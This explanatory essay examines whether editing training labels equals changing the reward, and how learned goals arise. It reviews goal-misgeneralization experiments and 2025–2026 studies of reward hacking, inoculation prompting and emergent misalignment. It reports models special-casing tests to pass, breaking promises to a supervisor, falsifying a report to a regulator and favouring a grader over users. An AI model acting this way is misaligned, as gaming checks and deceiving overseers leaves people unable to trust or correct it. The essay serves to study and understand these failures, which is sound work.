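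A little disagreement isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position over larger and larger areas, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though the rewards now distinguished the two goals. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned points only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent collected all of them first, including many it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often.

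Two parts of the same system can also learn different things from the same rewards. PPO trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to states at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable, and the policy ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the policy had been seeking the states the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall.

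Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the training with different random seeds and found that the preference varied between agents. It traced an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel of the image that the agent happened to use to detect its target.

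### What behaviour reveals about a new environment

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues limits how well an observer can recover the reward from the finished policy and use it to predict what the model will do elsewhere. The way reward is divided among an action's possible next states doesn't affect the Q-values in training, but it can matter a great deal once the probabilities of those states change.

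Suppose an action leads to one of two next states, with equal probability in training but with probabilities of 90% and 10% after deployment.

| Rewards for the two next states | Expected reward in training | Expected reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| −125.25 and 127.25 | 1 | −100 |

All three reward functions fit the training data perfectly. The last column could hold any number, because the two expected rewards give two independent equations for two unknown rewards. The theorem generalizes this: for any expected rewards chosen for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces them and leaves every Q-value in the training environment unchanged. Policies can be computed from Q-values, so watching the policy can't reveal more than the Q-values do.

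The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, the first column has a single entry and that freedom disappears. The theorem matters little for a language model that only writes text, because adding a token to a text gives the same longer text everywhere. It applies once the model uses tools. For example, if a command to delete a file always failed in the training sandbox, the training data contain no information about the reward for a deletion that succeeds.

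The theorem is also about what an observer can infer. A trained network is one particular set of weights, so it will do something definite with the delete command, but the labels and its behaviour in training don't determine which reward function would describe the network.

### Some reward fits any policy

One can read a reward off a trained policy, as direct preference optimisation does, but this doesn't show that the model pursues reward, because the same formula works for every policy that gives each response some probability. Suppose the arithmetic model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 came from throwing dice. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.5/0.333) \approx +0.41$ for guessing and, by the same formula, −0.11 for working and −0.51 for declining. The dice-made policy is exactly optimal for those rewards under the KL penalty. Without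 a penalty, a reward of zero for every response makes every policy optimal.

So the existence of an implicit reward is not evidence of a goal. The behavioural selection model can also fit any behaviour, because any behaviour can be described as a set of motives, each to do a particular thing in a particular situation. A goal explains behaviour only if it predicts that behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal.

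Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test, using earlier work on telling agents from devices. They compute the probability of a recorded trajectory in two ways. One averages over possible goals, assuming for each that the policy pursues it competently:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of goal $R$. The other averages over policies that need not pursue anything. If the first probability is higher, the trajectory counts as goal-directed.

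In a grid world where each possible goal was one square, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to the target's location in training and ignored the target's current location. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test distinguishes the two policies even though both have implicit rewards.

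Applying it to a language model would be much harder. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose. In the grid world they could list every square, but for a language model someone would have to decide whether "reach the right answer", "match the answer key" and "please the grader" all belong on the list of goals, and then find situations in which they lead to different actions.

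## What have experiments found about labels, rewards and learned goals?

Since 2025, several groups have put language models in situations where doing the task properly and getting a high grade require different actions, or have measured how often trained models cheat, break promises or behave harmfully. In some of these experiments, models trained on equally good labels learned different behaviour when the training prompts differed. This is consistent with the equivalence, because different prompts mean different states in the training triples.

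### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tried to teach a model to cheat by training it only on honest answers. They used programming problems that each had one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem, that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this prompt it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed, which left 146 examples.

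They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, the model hacked less afterwards. When they deleted it, the model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Deleting the prompt changed the context but left the target tokens and their coefficients of 1 the same.

The labels were perfect only in that no final answer was a hack. The filter left in ordinary mistakes. One of the ten randomly chosen responses in the post is a program that should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap. The filter also left in suspicious reasoning. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases before answering, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered adding "a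 simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but then gave a correct program.

Fine-tuning gives those reasoning tokens the same coefficient as the answer. A reward of 1 for an honest answer, without a baseline, would do the same, because a reward at the end counts towards every earlier token. The experiment therefore fits the equivalence, although it shows that labelling an answer correctly can still reinforce unwanted reasoning before it.

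### What a different prompt does to the update

A short calculation shows why deleting the prompt matters. Let $q(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ under the prompt that produced the text, and $p(v)$ its probability under the prompt used in training. If the trainer samples a token $u$ from $q$ and uses it as a target, the average push on the logit of $v$ is

$$\sum_u q(u)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v]-p(v)\big)=q(v)-p(v).$$

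If the trainer uses the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them, and keeps every response, $q$ equals $p$ at the start and the average update is zero. Filtering out the hacks changes $q$. If the trainer deletes the prompt before training, $p$ changes, and the update also teaches the model to write without the prompt as it did with it.

Suppose half of the training responses discuss passing the tests, but the model does so only 10% of the time without the prompt. If we treat this as a single choice, the average push towards discussing the tests is +0.4. With the prompt, the model might discuss them 55% of the time, and the push would be −0.05.

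This doesn't yet explain the extra hacking. The training data contain no hacks, and the new problems come from the same distribution, so a model that copied that distribution exactly would never hack on them. The hacking rate can rise only while the model fits the data incompletely. Suppose the model originally discusses the tests in 10% of its responses, and hacks in 40% of those and 2% of the others, or 5.8% overall. If training raises the share that discuss the tests to 50% and halves both hack rates, the overall rate rises to 10.5%.

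One reader of the post suggested that something like this happened, because the model's reasoning habits were easier to change than its answering habits. Another expected much longer training to bring the hack rate back down. The post tests neither idea, but its results with other models are consistent with both. After training without the prompt on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

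These results also count against *subliminal learning* as the full explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text through patterns that only related models share. An effect that depended entirely on those patterns should not have carried over to other base models. Subliminal learning may still have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

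Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, a model trained on hacks with the prompt can learn to hack when told to rather than by default. Training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking.

Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, thinks the result supports the view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A reader distinguished two versions of this view. The first is that training on a response reinforces the reasoning written in it. The experiment supports this version, which follows directly from the triples because the written reasoning consists of tokens. The second is that training also reinforces the hidden computation that produced those tokens. The experiment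 doesn't test this version. The gradient changes the weights in whatever way makes the tokens more likely, and those changes could strengthen a different computation.

Fine-tuning on the answers alone would show how much of the effect depends on the written reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not done it. They confirmed the effect only in this task and in a multiple-choice version of it. In that version, the model picked between an honest program and a hack, and no judge was needed. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

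### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests whether adding a prompt to training data that show an unwanted behaviour can keep that behaviour from spreading. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code, which can cause *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training. They left the code unchanged and added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. The resulting models didn't show emergent misalignment when tested with no system prompt or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

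Suppose a model writes insecure code with probability 5% under an ordinary prompt and 60% under the malicious one. The first supervised push towards insecure code is then 0.95 under the ordinary prompt and 0.40 under the malicious one. The smaller push also applies in a state that ordinary users never create, so the triples differ even though the labels are the same.

The models had still learned the behaviour. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite, had an effect. Each model uses the same weights for every prompt and evidently responds similarly to some very different instructions, so a label attached to one prompt also affects behaviour under others.

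*Recontextualisation* applies a similar edit to reinforcement learning. As Azarbal describes it, the trainer generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, attaches them to a prompt that tolerates it, and reinforces the model on the result. The policy did not generate the responses under the second prompt, which breaks one of the rules for harmless edits to the reward.

Suppose each response is a single choice between hacking and not hacking, and the model hacks 10% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 40% under the tolerant one. If every response earns a reward of 1, with no baseline, ordinary on-policy training has no effect on average. With recontextualisation, the average push towards hacking is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the same constant reward discourages hacking. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the average update unchanged only if the policy samples its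 actions in the same states in which it trains on them.

If the trainer subtracts the average reward, the constant again has no effect, but the prompt still matters. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest answer, and the model hacks 10% of the time under the discouraging prompt. The average reward is then 0.1 and the advantage of a hack is 0.9, so the average push on the logits towards hacking is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This push is the same whichever prompt the trainer attaches, because the coefficients average to zero and the term containing $p$ cancels. Even with the same reward, coefficients and average push, attaching the discouraging prompt teaches the model to hack when told not to, while attaching the tolerant prompt teaches it to hack when allowed.

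In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied misalignment that arose from reward hacking in production training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work and OpenAI's research found that training on overt hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the hack was permitted partly prevented this. The permission didn't change the reward for hacking, only the context in which the model earned it.

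Højmark and colleagues suggest that permission helps because it narrows the gap between what the trainer asks for and what the trainer rewards. They also cite 2026 work in which models trained with prompts that give this permission still generalised in undesirable ways. Another option is to edit the reward to remove the loophole, and *Steering RL Training* includes such a run as a baseline when comparing interventions against hacking.

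### Harmful behaviour after either kind of training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment after both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The equivalence gives no reason to expect it after only one of them. They edited the target responses in the supervised experiments and what earned reward in the reinforcement learning experiments. They compared the networks' internal activity before and after training and identified a feature that they associate with a "toxic persona". After training, some of the models' written reasoning explicitly mentioned personas other than ChatGPT.

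Positive coefficients on harmful responses would strengthen a persona that makes those responses more likely, whether a person or a reward function supplied the coefficients. This fits the finding that both methods produce the same kind of behaviour. But that finding doesn't show that they produce equal amounts of it, or that they gave the responses equal coefficients.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied the supervised case more closely in four open-weight models. They separated the models' internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few components. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.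 Directly strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned responses almost to its original level.

They then tested whether human-written text would have the same effect. Fine-tuning on the original documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. One plausible reason is that the state differs, since a harmful sentence in a document follows earlier text from that document, while a harmful response follows a user's request, as it would in a conversation. But turning the documents into synthetic responses also changed the target tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from context.

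### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that always does what its grader rewards may look exactly like one that does what its developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

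The researchers instilled each belief by supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI system responding to it, because the model might simply have imitated that response.

Changing only a model's belief about the grader couldn't show whose preferences the model was following. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too, and in early tests models did make inferences of this kind. The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses A more often than the second does, the model is following the grader's preference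 over the users'.

The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they had chosen. To build a model that pleased graders, they told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf and kept only the trajectories that ended in an action the grader preferred. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared as its own aim, and fine-tuned the original model on these trajectories. On short Python tasks, the fine-tuned model sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points when choosing between two ways of building lists.

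This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence about the equivalence between editing labels and changing the reward. Fine-tuning alone, with a coefficient of 1 on the selected responses, produced a model that followed what it believed a grader wanted. The researchers also edited the context, so that the model learned to do without the instruction what it had first done with it. The experiment shows that supervised labels can instil reward-seeking, but not that they often do so by accident, since the labels were chosen for that purpose.

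The check worked less well for a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader against users on three of the four coding evaluations. The researchers point out that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before any of this training, and that the gap moved towards users afterwards.

#### The results for o3

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three neutral coding styles with every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They tested each combination in two directions, so they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively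 little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
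|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

The documents were the same for both checkpoints, so the difference between the rows comes from the reinforcement learning that separates the checkpoints or from a side effect of it. For example, later checkpoints may have absorbed the documents better. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the change. However, the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations, and in some environments the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. At the early checkpoint,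 both sets of documents also lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because any discussion of honesty makes a model more honest.

Other observations support the same conclusion. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That representation was evidently helping the model earn reward, and further updates would strengthen it under that condition.

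The effect was also larger in models trained to reward hack. Redwood Research had separately trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to do this. On the list-building choice, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5 the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's judgement that the Kimi model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

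The rise during reinforcement learning did not replicate when vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on checkable rewards. This doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the models and their training differ. But it does mean that reward-based updates don't produce reward-seeking with every starting model and set of tasks, and the equivalence doesn't imply that they would.

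### One reward, several traits

The o3 experiment compares different amounts of training, while Soubki and colleagues kept the reward rule fixed and changed the prompts. In their arithmetic experiment, a small Qwen model earned reward only for correct answers but learned to follow users' hints. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in different runs, and a sixth set of runs had no hints. For each random seed, the arithmetic problems were the same in all six conditions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question.

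To test whether a trained model was following the hints, the researchers showed it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint named that option. They found that training hints had to be right only half the time for the model to follow almost every wrong hint.

Changing the hints changed the coefficients as well as the states. Under the same reward function, following a hint that is right 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.9, and following one that is right 10% of the time earns 0.1. If the model's current average reward is 0.4, the advantage of following the hint is +0.5 in the first case and −0.3 in the second. A trainer can therefore make the same reward function encourage or discourage following hints by changing how often they are right, without mislabelling any answer.

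A simulation in the same paper shows this without a neural network. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and the reward depended on an action's hidden quality. The researchers added a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality, either positively or negatively. Under the same reward function, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

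The Price equation, which the researchers use to track these changes, needs a second term if training can change how strongly a *given* output shows the trait. In full it is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s],$$

where $s$ is the trait score, $\omega$ is an output's new probability divided by its old one, and $\Delta s$ is the change in that output's score. For visible behaviour, such as agreeing with a hint, the second term is zero, because the text is the same whichever checkpoint wrote it. A goal is different, since two networks can write the same honest answer for different reasons. When Soubki and colleagues measured internal features, they removed the second term by training only the layers above the one they were measuring. Their tests therefore don't cover changes in how a network represents something as it learns, which could include changes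 in its goals.

Apollo Research published a related framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. One possible pressure is variety in the training tasks, which can favour reward-seeking in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. Suppose a trainer spreads 1,000 updates evenly across environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 100 updates if there are ten environments, and ten updates if there are 100. A habit that helps in every environment can gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases.

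Here, changing the mix of tasks changes the states, actions and coefficients together. The toy model's result is compatible with the equivalence between editing labels and changing the reward, because it concerns which patterns the updates reinforce. By the same reasoning, training on a supervised dataset drawn from many tasks should favour any strategy that predicts the labels in all of them.

### Matching the coefficients

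None of these experiments trained one model with supervised learning and another with rewards on the same triples and then compared the two models' learned goals. If the two methods matched exactly, they would produce identical networks, so the comparison would only check the software.

Matching only part of a training run would be more informative. A trainer could record a run in which reward-seeking increases, then train three copies of the starting model on the same responses, one with the original coefficients, one with the negative coefficients set to zero and one with the prompts changed. Applying the contrastive test to each copy would show which part of the record made the model favour its grader. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of fresh samples and negative coefficients in a similar way, but they measured forgetting. Studies of reward-seeking have so far compared checkpoints,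 which differ in all of these respects at once.
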